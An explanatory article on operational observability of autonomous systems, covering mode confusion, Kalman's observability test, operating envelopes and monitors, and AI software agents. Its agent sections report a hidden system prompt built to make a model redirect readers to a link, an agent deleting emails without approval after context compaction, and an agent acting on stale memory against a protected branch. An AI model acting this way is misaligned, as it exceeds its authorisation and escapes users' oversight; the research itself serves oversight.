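# Operational observability for autonomous systems: state, operating envelope, confidence and incident timelines

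## What operators of autonomous systems need to see

Operational observability is the degree to which the operators of an autonomous system can tell, in time to act, what the system is doing, what limits it must operate within, how confident it is and what has just happened. An operator is a person responsible for the system while it runs, who may be on board, monitoring it remotely or on call. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a period of time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, aircraft autopilots, ship navigation systems, and control systems for power stations and chemical plants. They also include AI software agents, which use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by operating other software.

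Automation has changed operators' work but has not removed the need for them. Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 software incident reports, identified 189 in which automation played a part, and found that people had to intervene in 75% of those. The share across all faults is probably lower, because companies seldom write up faults that the software repaired by itself.

Operators need to see what an automated system is doing partly because it acts on a model of the world that may be wrong. When the model is wrong, an action can fit it perfectly and still do harm, and the system may not register a fault. Someone outside the system then has to spot the mismatch, which requires some visible sign of it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such literal-minded machines in 1950. Woods (2025), who has studied cockpit automation since the early 1990s, applies the warning to AI software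 agents and adds that more capable agents do more damage when they misbehave.

### Three meanings of "observability"

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and was introduced there by the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. A system's state is the set of values that, with future inputs, determines what the system will do next. An aircraft's state includes its position, speed and attitude. Sensors rarely measure all of these values directly. Detectors at each end of a road tunnel, for example, register how many vehicles enter and leave, and how fast, but the positions of the vehicles inside have to be estimated. Control theorists call a system observable if its outputs alone are enough to work out its current state, whatever course the system takes, and they have an exact test for this. An algorithm does the estimating, and the definition doesn't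 involve a human reader.

Software engineers borrowed the term and use it more loosely. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, which introduces a widely used set of tools for instrumenting programs, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings, including questions about problems nobody foresaw. The answers come from three kinds of data. A log is a timestamped message from a component. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate. A trace follows one request through every service that handles it. For a web page request, the trace might list the gateway, the application and the database in order, with the time each took. By this standard, a program is well instrumented when its developers can troubleshoot a fault without adding more instruments. These developers have search tools and often have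 hours to use them.

In the operational sense, observability means that a person can see what the system is doing in time to act. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked that users be able to see an automated agent's current and upcoming actions in relation to the state of the process being controlled. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, pilot surveys and incident reports from highly automated airliners. Crews who had misunderstood the automation generally found out from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays, for example when it flew past the point where it should have begun its descent. By then there might be too little time left to recover.

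A system can therefore be observable in both the control theorist's and the software engineer's sense without giving its operator enough information. Its computers may estimate its full state accurately and its logs may record every decision, while the operator's only screen shows just a moving dot.

### An invented delivery drone

Suppose a delivery drone flies a parcel to a landing spot behind a house. It hovers there while a camera model, which is software trained on pictures of landing spots, checks whether the ground is clear. If the model classifies the ground as clear, the drone descends. A remote operator watches this drone and nine others, and can tell it to wait, land or come home.

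The ratio of ten drones to one operator is modest by industry standards. DroneDJ (2023) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had given the delivery company Matternet permission for one pilot to fly twenty drones. Two years earlier the company had applied for three. DroneDJ also cited a McKinsey estimate that twenty drones per pilot would cut the cost of a delivery to about $1.50 to $2, which gives companies a commercial reason to raise the number. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Zipline, another delivery company, also lets one remote pilot operate several aircraft at once. An operator who divided attention evenly would have six seconds a minute for each of ten drones, or three seconds for each of twenty.

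### Four questions

Woods and Sarter, building on Earl Wiener's cockpit observations, list the questions that crews of the first highly automated airliners asked about their automation: what it was doing now, what it would do next, why it had done what it did, and how they had got into the current mode. The questions that organise this subject are similar, with one addition.

Operators need to know what the system is doing and what it will do next. Much of that depends on its mode, a discrete state in which the system follows a particular set of rules. The invented drone has separate modes for cruising, hovering and descending, and the same gust of wind calls for a different response in each. An operator who has the mode wrong will also predict the next move wrongly. Operators can easily mistake the mode when the system changes it without being told to. Woods and Sarter describe autoflight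 systems that switched modes based on earlier pilot inputs, sensed conditions and their own internal logic. Pilots complained that these changes went unnoticed unless somebody stared at the panel. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, its users did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing.

Operators need to see which limits apply to the system. An autonomous system's operating envelope is the set of conditions and behaviours within which its makers expect it to work safely. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of the envelope that they write down as external conditions, such as place, weather and speed. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives a car on the motorway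 while a person stays ready to take over. In the version it describes, a driver can switch Drive Pilot on only on a German autobahn, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. The car asks the driver to take control if there is heavy rain, thick fog or a construction site.

An operator can use a list like that to see what might stop the system, but more often needs to know the active constraint, the limit that is shaping or blocking the system's action right now. Suppose the invented drone hovers over the garden and does not descend. On the map, it appears as the same stationary dot whatever the cause. If the wind is above the limit, the operator can wait for a lull. If the camera model has detected a child on the grass, waiting may also work, but the operator will want to look at the picture first. If a patch of airspace has just closed,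 the operator needs to send the drone home.

A monitor checks for departures from the operating envelope while the system runs, and either reports them or acts on them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and industry documents, describes monitoring that ranges from periodic inspection by engineers to software that detects problems and raises alerts without human involvement. When the monitor detects that the system cannot continue, the system should move to its fallback, a safe condition such as a stop or a landing.

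*How sure is it?* This question is the addition, since none of the pilots' questions in Woods and Sarter's list is about how confident the automation was. Crews wanted to know which programmed rule was running, but the landing-spot model can run exactly as its designers intended and still mistake a pale tarpaulin over a pond for a patio. Confidence is the system's own numerical or verbal statement of how likely it is to be right, such as a 95% probability that the ground is clear. The figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 in 100 of the spots the model rates at 95% turn out to be clear.

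A model's confidence is hardest to trust on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike its training data. Naveed and colleagues explain that models tend to do well on familiar data and badly on data far from it, and that the correct answers needed to check a model are often missing while it runs. Monitors therefore use substitutes, such as measuring how far incoming data have drifted from the training data. A drift warning indicates that the scene is unfamiliar, but does not establish that the model is wrong.

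*What happened?* An event timeline is a human-readable, ordered record of state changes, decisions, alerts and human actions. An investigator may study it for weeks, but an operator who turns to the invented drone after a minute on another one needs to see the last few entries at a glance: arrived, judged the spot clear, began to descend, stopped, climbed. Nolan (2023), speaking to engineers who run large software services, recommended summaries that do not overwhelm, with exact times and full detail available underneath. She also advised explaining why automation took each action and making constraints visible, but not strongly suggesting a cause. A hurried reader can pursue the wrong fault if the display offers a diagnosis.

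### What the operator makes of it

Operators have to take in and understand what a screen shows them. Researchers on human performance call the resulting understanding situation awareness. The standard account, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The operator of the hypothetical drone perceives that it is hovering with 30% of its battery left, understands that wind is blocking its descent, and projects that in four minutes it will have only enough charge to fly home.

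Observability describes the system and its displays, while situation awareness describes the person using them, so one can be good when the other is poor. Operators can miss information on a clear display when they are tired, and experienced operators can often guess correctly from a bad one. Woods and Sarter argue that clumsy cockpit automation caused so few accidents partly because crews worked around it in this way.

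### Who is watching, and how much time they have

The time available depends on how quickly the situation can turn dangerous and on what the system can safely do while it waits for a person. For an operator on board, it can be very short. A car at 60 km/h covers nearly 17 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up and make sense of the road has travelled more than 80 metres before acting. A remote driver, who steers and brakes over a data link, has the same problem and also loses time to the delay in the video and the commands.

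A remote assistant gives a driverless system advice or information, such as confirming that a lane is closed, but does not drive it. If the vehicle can stop safely and wait, the assistant can take as long to respond as the drivers behind will tolerate. A fleet supervisor watches many vehicles and steps in where needed, so time spent noticing which vehicle needs attention reduces the time left to deal with it. In the US, the FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight would require flight coordinators, who have a similar role of overseeing flights and intervening when safety requires it, and an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The rule is not yet final. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, it has been under regulatory review since July 10, 2026, and is due by December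 7.

The best-documented time limits for responding are those for on-call engineers, who handle alerts about software services. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others, and relates them to how much downtime a service is allowed. A service with a 99.99% availability target can be down for about 13 minutes a quarter, so engineers have to respond to the alert and fix the problem within that time. On a Google podcast, an engineer responsible for the network linking the company's systems to the internet recalled having three minutes after an alert to be at a computer working on the problem.

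Operators in any role feel more pressed for time when something goes wrong. The more unusual and fast-moving the situation, the more information they have to gather and communicate to cope with it, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle. A display that takes some effort to interpret is a minor problem during quiet periods but a serious one in an emergency.

### Seeing, explaining and intervening

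Before the hypothetical drone descends, its operator needs to see the camera model's judgement of whether the garden is clear, the confidence of that judgement, and a warning if the garden looks unlike anything in the training pictures. Providing this information is easily confused with explaining the model's internals, which means studying how the numbers inside a neural network produce its output. Even a full explanation would not help the operator if it arrived the next day. Knowing which features of the image led the model to judge the garden clear may help the engineers who retrain it, but the operator does not need to know this.

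Christoffersen and Woods named authority to intervene as a second requirement beside observability. They called it directability, meaning that users must be able to redirect the automation fluently when they see the need. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that summarised the public comments on the proposed US drone rule, reported that flight coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly, and that industry groups objected to losing manual control. A coordinator under such a rule might see precisely what was going wrong but have only a few commands to respond with. An operator with full manual control but a poor display may take over at the wrong moment.

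### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish that a given set of outputs is insufficient to reveal a state, but it cannot predict whether a person will notice what the outputs do reveal. Tests of monitors on recorded data count missed hazards and false alarms only for those data. Experiments with operators can isolate the effect of a display, but usually in a simulator and over a short time. Observation of deployed systems shows how often people have to step in, but seldom what would have happened with a different display. Accident investigations reconstruct in great detail what an operator could see, but the cases are selected because they ended badly, and Woods and Sarter caution that hindsight makes the missed clue look obvious. Rules and tests for event records establish what a system must store, but they do not show that anyone can read it in time. The evidence is strongest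 where different kinds agree, as they did for airliners. Woods and Sarter found the same breakdowns between crew and automation directly in full-mission simulations, occasionally and mostly without harm in everyday flying, and in a small number of accidents.

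## What a state model reveals and what it hides

Operators usually monitor an autonomous system through a display based on a state model, which describes the states the system can be in and how it moves between them. The model may omit something that matters, such as a faulty sensor, or give one name to two conditions that behave differently. An operator can then watch the display closely and still be wrong about what happens next. Before the system goes into service, engineers can use a test from control theory to find, on paper, values that do not affect the sensor readings, and a check from computer science to find modes that share a label.

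### Kalman's test

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, set out the exact test of observability for linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. He described such a system with two equations:

dx/dt = Fx + Gu

y = Hx

Here x is the list of state values, u is the commands and y is the sensor readings. F describes how the state changes by itself, G how commands change it, and H how the state values combine to produce the readings. The system is completely observable if there is no way to rewrite the state so that one part affects neither the readings nor the rest of the state. Such a part could take any value without changing the readings.

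When F, G and H stay constant over time, checking observability takes only arithmetic. For a state with n values, an engineer stacks H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹ in one table. The first block describes the readings, the next their rate of change, and so on. The table's rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that can be made by combining the others. The system is observable exactly when the rank is n.

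Suppose the invented delivery drone flies in a straight line at constant speed while a satellite receiver reports its position along the line. The state has two values, position and velocity. The reading equals the position, which gives the row (1, 0), and its rate of change equals the velocity, which gives the row (0, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix they form has rank 2, equal to the number of state values. Readings of 100, 103 and 106 metres, taken one second apart, therefore give a velocity of 3 metres a second, although no instrument measures speed.

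Now suppose the receiver also has a constant offset of unknown size. The offset is a third state value, and the reading is the position plus the offset.

| | Position | Velocity | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its rate of change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rate of change of that | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is all zeros, so the rank is 2 out of 3. Readings of 100, 103 and 106 metres could equally come from a drone that started at 100 metres with a perfect receiver or one that started at 95 metres with a receiver that reads 5 metres too high. The readings give a velocity of 3 metres a second in both cases, but they give only the sum of position and offset. A display that relies on this receiver alone cannot show the error, however well it is designed.

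Watching for longer doesn't help because, as the textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* explains, further rates of change only add rows that are combinations of the table's existing rows. Manoeuvring doesn't help either, because in Kalman's theory observability depends on the outputs and not on the inputs. A second instrument can help. A camera that measures position without an offset, by sighting a marker at a known location, adds the row (1, 0, 0) and raises the rank to 3. A second satellite receiver with its own unknown offset is less useful, because there are then four values to find and the rank is only 3. If the receivers disagree, at least one is wrong, but there is no way to tell which from their readings alone.

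An unobservable system can behave in ways that nobody can determine from its available outputs (Gilbert, 1963). Kalman's example is a circuit containing a coil and a capacitor. One combination of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge responds to the applied voltage but never affects the current that an observer measures. Kalman also proved that feeding signals into a system and recording its responses identifies only the part that is both controllable and observable. A manufacturer who tests a drone only through the readings on the operator's screen faces the same limitation. Kalman's results cover linear systems, and engineers have since extended the observability test to nonlinear ones, often as a condition that holds only near a particular state.

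### Estimates and residuals

Real readings are noisy, so they never fit the equations exactly. Engineers therefore use a state estimator, which IEEE describes as reconstructing the full state from a limited set of sensor measurements. An estimator such as the Kalman filter keeps a best guess of the state and a spread, which is how far the true state is likely to be from that guess. It first predicts the next state from the model, which widens the spread. It then compares the prediction with the new reading and moves the guess towards whichever is more reliable, which narrows the spread.

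Suppose the estimator predicts that the drone is at 106 metres and the receiver reads 110, each with a spread of 2 metres. Since both are equally reliable, the new estimate is 108 metres, with a spread of about 1.4. The 4-metre gap is called the residual. Two independent errors with spreads of 2 metres combine to give a spread of about 2.8, so a gap of 4 metres is unremarkable. A gap of 14 metres would be five times that spread, and either the model or the sensor would almost certainly be wrong.

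A large residual is often the first sign of trouble, because it can appear before the drone has strayed far enough for anyone to notice. It doesn't identify the cause, which might be a gust, a damaged rotor or a jump in the receiver's readings. If the receiver develops an offset in mid-flight, the residual is large at first but shrinks within a few updates as the estimate moves towards the wrong readings. The screen then looks normal, and an operator who was watching another drone will miss the warning unless the display holds it until somebody acknowledges it. An offset that was there from the start produces no residual, because the prediction and the reading are wrong by the same amount.

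A display therefore shows the system's estimate of the world, and the controller usually steers by the same estimate. If the receiver reads 5 metres too high, the controller flies the drone until the estimate matches the landing spot at 200 metres. The screen shows the drone on target, but it is actually hovering at 195 metres, over the flower bed. A narrow spread doesn't rule out this error, because the estimator calculates the spread from the errors its designers allowed for, and those did not include an offset.

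### Two modes behind one label

An operator needs to know the system's mode as well as continuous quantities such as position and velocity. Kalman noted that his main theorem matches an earlier one by E. F. Moore about finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of discrete states. In Moore's theory, two states are indistinguishable if no experiment with inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Operators more often face modes that can be told apart, but only too late, because the display looks the same in both until the machine does what the operator needed to foresee.

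Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for finding such cases in 2002. An analyst writes down two models. The machine model lists every mode and every event that changes it, including changes the machine makes by itself. The user model lists the modes and changes that an operator would expect from the manual, the training and the display. The analyst then composes the two by stepping both through the same events and recording every combination they can reach. If the operator would infer one mode while the machine is in another, the interface has an error state. The analyst also looks for controls that do more than the user model includes, and for options in the user model that the machine does not offer.

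Suppose the invented drone's software starts a wind hold when the wind exceeds a limit and resumes the descent when the wind drops. An operator hold lasts from when the operator presses Hold until they press Resume. The screen shows "HOLDING" for both, and according to the manual, a holding drone waits for instructions.

| Machine mode | Display | Event | What the drone does | What the operator expects |
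|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator hold | HOLDING | Wind drops | Stays | Stays |
| Wind hold | HOLDING | Wind drops | Descends | Stays |
| Wind hold | HOLDING | Operator presses Hold | Stays in wind hold, because the software ignores the command | Stays until Resume |

The first two rows have the same display and the same event but different outcomes, so the operator cannot predict from the screen what the drone will do. The third row is worse. An operator who wants the drone to stay put presses the right button, but the display does not change because it already reads "HOLDING". The operator tells the customer it is safe to clear some toys off the lawn, the wind drops, and the drone descends.

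The designer can fix the first problem with separate labels, such as "HOLDING: WIND, WILL RESUME BY ITSELF" and "HOLDING: OPERATOR". Fixing the second also requires the software to accept the Hold command during a wind hold. Repeating the check on the revised design would show whether any mismatch remained. Two modes can safely share a label if the difference never matters for the operator's task, so the analyst has to decide in advance what the operator needs to predict.

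Three modes are easy to check by hand, but software with twenty on-off settings has more than a million combinations. For these, analysts use model checkers, programs that search every reachable combination and print the steps leading to any violation. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review such work in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* and describe its value as mathematical proof about an appropriately scaled model. The scaling is a weakness, because simplifying the machine may remove the transition that causes the accident. The user model is also an assumption about people, who forget manuals and learn shortcuts from colleagues. The check can prove that a display leaves room for confusion, but researchers need simulator studies to find out how often pilots lose track of the mode.

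### What a state record should contain

A state record is the set of facts a display needs to keep up to date for its operator. At 14:32:10, the invented drone's record might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mode | Wind hold, since 14:31:40 |
| Goal | Leave the parcel at the landing spot |
| Next intended action | Descend once the wind has stayed below 8 m/s for ten seconds |
| Active constraint | Wind limit of 8 m/s, set by the manufacturer, does not lapse |
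| Authority | The software may resume; the remote operator may hold, land or recall |
| Values and their age | Wind 9.5 m/s, 1 second old; position, half a second old; battery 31%, 20 seconds old |

Showing the next intended action removes the ambiguity that caused the trouble in the previous example, because the operator can read that the drone will descend by itself instead of deducing it from the mode. Showing the goal helps when the action looks odd. A drone flying away from the customer's house may be lost, or it may be going around closed airspace on its way there.

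The operator needs to know who set an active constraint and when it lapses, as well as its name, such as "wind limit", to work out who can lift it and whether waiting makes sense. A manufacturer's wind limit is permanent, whereas a supervisor may have closed the airspace over a school only until 15:00. The authority field shows who has control of a drone. Without it, two people who share a fleet, or hand over at the end of a shift, may each assume that the other has control of a drone that is waiting for an answer.

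Every value also needs an age, because a value that has stopped updating looks the same as one that is steady. If the data link fails while the drone is flying at 12 metres a second, a five-second-old position can be 60 metres out, but the dot on the map looks no different. During the 2003 North American blackout, operators in one control room did not know that their alarm software had stalled. The display must therefore mark stale values, which it can do by greying them out, printing their age, and drawing a circle around the last known position that widens until a new reading arrives, just as an estimator's spread does.

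How soon a state model should mark a value as stale depends on how fast the value changes. A minute-old battery reading is usually still useful, but a minute-old position is not. The model must also count a value's age from when it was measured. If a screen redraws an old position every second and stamps it with the redraw time, the position will always look current.

### Learned systems and hidden text

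A conventional autopilot has modes because its programmers wrote them, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have none. Its internal state consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and no particular set of them has to correspond to "giving way" or "looking for a gap". Designers can train a second model to apply such labels to the network's behaviour, but those labels are estimates and can be wrong. Designers can also surround the network with ordinary software that has real modes and limits what the network may do in each. The display then shows the software's mode reliably but gives only a vague picture of the network's state.

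Language models have a simpler state in one respect. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a dynamical system whose state is its context, the window of recent text from which it produces the next token (a word or piece of a word). When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, an observer can read the whole state from its visible output. Before then, the observer also needs to see the opening prompt.

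The result fails if the provider adds a system prompt containing instructions the user cannot see. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different hidden prompts on two older models and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text was 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. These percentages are weak evidence about current products, because the test prompts were single tokens and the models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers also constructed a hidden prompt that made LLaMA-2-7B give its usual answer up to a chosen point and then direct the reader to a link. This proves that a user can see normal output for some time before a model's hidden instructions change its behaviour.

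### The scattered state of a software agent

An AI software agent's state includes much more than its context. *Planarian* (2026), a proposal for managing agents' state, counts the local machine's files and running processes, and the condition of remote services, as part of that state. Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. An operator could in principle inspect all of this, but seldom in time to stop the agent's next action.

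The context also changes during long tasks. When it grows too large, the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, may replace it with a summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it can delete constraints that still apply. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The agent complied at first. The summary then left out that instruction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The work continued smoothly throughout, with no visible sign that the constraint was gone.

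Estimates of how much compaction loses vary with the test. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than specifications of what to build. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a harsher test suite in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most of them. An operator's display should take its constraints from such a pinned list, and the harness should give the agent the same list. Otherwise, the display may show a limit that no longer affects the agent's choices.

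Asking the agent about its own state is a poor substitute for measuring it. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) tested four models and found that they were badly wrong about how much text their context held. It proposes giving the agent a harness-generated dashboard with this information, and an archive from which it can recover whatever a summary left out. The dashboard's measurements would also be useful to an operator.

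Persistent memory adds the problem of stale values. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe each stored record by its key, its value, its time and freshness, the scope in which it applies, and its source and authority. Most of these correspond to fields in the drone's record, but scope is an addition that software agents need because a rule about one code repository may be false in the next. In their example, an agent's memory contains an old note that a project branch is unprotected. The branch has since become protected, and the agent tries to overwrite it. The note was accurate when stored and came from a trustworthy source, so checking its source would not have revealed the problem.

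Peng and colleagues measured the effect on 150 coding tasks by changing only one memory record. The share of tasks completed correctly and safely fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. They chose records that the tasks depended on, so the figures measure how much harm one bad record can do, not how often such harm occurs. They also examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept acting on outdated information despite evidence against it.

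Their remedy is software that tests which records matter before the agent takes an action with outside effects. It removes or changes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record was critical to the decision. The software then checks that record against the current files or, if the record concerns the developer's intentions, asks the developer. With this procedure, correct and safe outcomes on the corrupted tasks rose to 93.3%, with no unsafe actions. It could help an operator whose agent has hundreds of stored notes by picking out the few that the next action depends on.

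When memory software merges notes, it can also keep a claim but drop the restrictions on its use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to gather an agent's state in one place. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) keeps the request, the actions so far, the evidence from tools, and the steps and budget used, so people can inspect why the agent continued or stopped. *FlowState* (2026) stores what the tools returned separately from the agent's judgements about plans and risks. This helps an operator tell whether "the backup is complete" came from the backup program or from the language model.

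Other designs give agents the modes they lack. *SHERPA* (2025) has designers write a set of named states and permitted transitions, based on how people do the task well. In *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent that runs engineering simulations moves between states such as generation, verification and refinement. It has a separate state for asking the engineer questions during planning, and it enters a recoverable pause if the agent itself fails. An operator can read the name of the current state at a glance, and an analyst could apply Degani and Heymann's check to the transitions.

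The label describes the workflow, however, and the language model can still act unexpectedly within a state. An agent in the verification state may have verified nothing. *PolicyGuide* (2026) has a language model update a list of open requests, with the current step and next action for each, and requires it to cite evidence before it marks a step as satisfied, but the entry is still a model's judgement. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) is stricter. It keeps the goal, the current step, the number of attempts and the definition of "done" in one durable record, and attaches an automated test to every step. The agent moves on only when the test passes, so a step shown as complete on the operator's screen has passed its test, whatever the agent claims. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) likewise distinguishes designs that count a step as done only on evidence that it ran. Even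 then, the operator depends on the quality of the test, since one that checks only whether a backup file exists will also pass when the file is empty.

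## Defining an operating envelope and checking it while the system runs

Operators need to know what state a system is in and how close it is to its limits. A drone flying at 114 metres has 36 metres of room if its ceiling is 150 metres, but only 6 if its ceiling is 120. Before a display can show that margin, engineers have to write the limits down, turn them into rules a computer can check, and decide how early an alert should sound.

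### How different industries write down their limits

Carmakers describe the limits of an automated driving system as an operational design domain (ODD). SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the conditions that engineers specifically designed a driving system to handle, including weather, place, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. Another standard, ISO 34503, provides a vocabulary for listing these conditions. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE leaves the term "operating condition" undefined and that the standards don't clearly distinguish the operational domain from the ODD. The operational domain covers all the surroundings that vehicles may encounter. A vehicle's ODD is the part of that domain it can handle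 safely, and it changes whenever the manufacturer changes a sensor.

Aviation regulators have adapted the term for machine learning. Torens, Gupta and colleagues explain in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system can operate safely and "ODD" for those in which one machine-learning component can. An aircraft may be fit to fly at night while its camera model, trained only on daylight images, is outside its ODD. Nobody should then rely on the function that model provides, even though the aircraft is otherwise healthy.

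For many drone flights in Europe, the applicant follows a risk assessment method called SORA and draws the limits on a map. The flight geography is the space where the drone is meant to fly. A contingency volume around it gives the drone room to stray while the crew or the software brings it back. A ground buffer outside that volume is large enough to contain a drone that comes down after somebody ends its flight. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues point out in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that under SORA an operation can be safe even if the aircraft is not. A drone that crashes once every thousand hours may be acceptable over empty land, so the envelope has to include what is on the ground below.

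The newest rules are for autonomous cargo ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted them in May 2026. They took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the expected deadline for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force in January 2032.

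In IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the operational envelope describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship, including how people and software divide the work. Each system also has its own ODD, which covers external conditions and internal events such as component failure. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, similarly treats the envelope as the ODD plus system configurations, state transitions and task allocation.

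| Sector | Written limits | What they cover | What should happen outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ODD (SAE J3016) | One driving system or feature | The car asks the driver to take over, or moves to a safe condition |
| Aircraft with machine learning | ODD (EASA) | One machine-learning component | The aircraft or its pilot stops relying on the component |
| Drones | Flight geography and contingency volume (SORA) | One operation over a given area | The crew or software brings the drone back or ends the flight |
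| Ships | Operational envelope (IMO) | The whole ship | The ship enters a fallback state |

An "outside ODD" alert is therefore more serious in some industries than in others. On a ship, it may not require a change of course. If fog makes a ship's cameras unusable but its radar still works well enough for safe navigation, the camera system has left its ODD but the ship is still within its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state and notify its crew and remote operators. A ship that is outside its envelope but has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state. A single "fault" light would not show which of these states the ship is in.

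IMO also expects each autonomous system to detect whether it is within its ODD, and expects operators to have "ample time" and enough information to take over. It does not specify how long "ample time" is, so designers have to calculate it.

### From a sentence to a checkable rule

Written limits leave room for interpretation. Shakeri takes a system that may drive only on motorways, where the law bans pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h, and rewrites its ODD as three statements:

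- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement compares one attribute with one value, so a computer can check whether it is true at a given time and place. The rewriting also changes the meaning slightly. "Up to 60" allows exactly 60, but the third statement does not. The ban on pedestrians was a legal fact about motorways, whereas the second statement depends on whether anybody is actually on the road, which the car has to detect.

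Many limits also involve time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic in 2004 for rules about measurements that vary continuously. It has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which can carry a time window. For the invented delivery drone, a rule for the cruise might be:

always (30 m ≤ altitude ≤ 120 m)

A true-or-false verdict gives an operator no warning, because it stays "true" until the drone breaks the rule. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) contrasts such qualitative verdicts with quantitative ones, which measure how far a system is from breaking a rule or how badly it has broken it. In signal temporal logic, the quantitative verdict is the robustness score, which is positive when the system satisfies the rule and negative when the system violates it.

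To score the drone, the monitor calculates the distance to each limit and keeps the smaller one, because the drone must stay within both. "Always" means it must do so at every sample, so the monitor then keeps the smallest result over time.

| Altitude | Distance above 30 m | Distance below 120 m | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 50 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 100 m | 70 m | 20 m | 20 m |
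| 114 m | 84 m | 6 m | 6 m |

The drone's robustness score is 6 metres. For "eventually", the monitor keeps the largest result instead, because one success is enough. Schirmer and colleagues describe a flight rule that requires an experimental NASA aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a takeoff command. If its highest altitude in that time were 640 feet, the score would be 40 feet. If it were 570 feet, the score would be minus 30 feet.

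Engineers also use these scores to find faults before a system goes into service. Schirmer and colleagues describe work at Toyota in which the score guides a series of simulations towards failure. If raising a car's cruising speed lowers the score for keeping a safe distance, later simulations raise it further until the car breaks the rule or the search stops.

A single score is harder to interpret when a rule combines different units. If the drone is 6 metres below its ceiling and 2 metres a second below its speed limit, the smaller number is 2, but that does not make the speed limit the more urgent problem. To compare the margins, designers can divide each one by the width of its permitted range. Converting the margins into time is often more useful for an operator.

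### Setting alert thresholds by response time

At 114 metres, the invented drone is 6 metres below its ceiling. If it is climbing at 1.5 metres a second, it will reach the ceiling in 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 seconds. If its operator needs 8 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and send a command, an alert at 114 metres comes 4 seconds too late, even though the drone still satisfies every rule in its envelope.

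The designer can work backwards from the operator's response time. In 8 seconds the drone climbs 8 × 1.5 = 12 metres, so the alert has to sound by 108 metres. In general:

alert margin = closing speed × (response time + delays) + stopping distance

The delays include data-link latency and the interval between readings. If the three readings in the table were about ten seconds apart, a monitor with a threshold of 108 metres would not have alerted at 100 metres and would have given its first alert at 114. With one reading a second, the drone could still climb 1.5 metres past the threshold before the monitor detected it, so the threshold should be 106.5 metres, minus a small allowance for the stopping distance.

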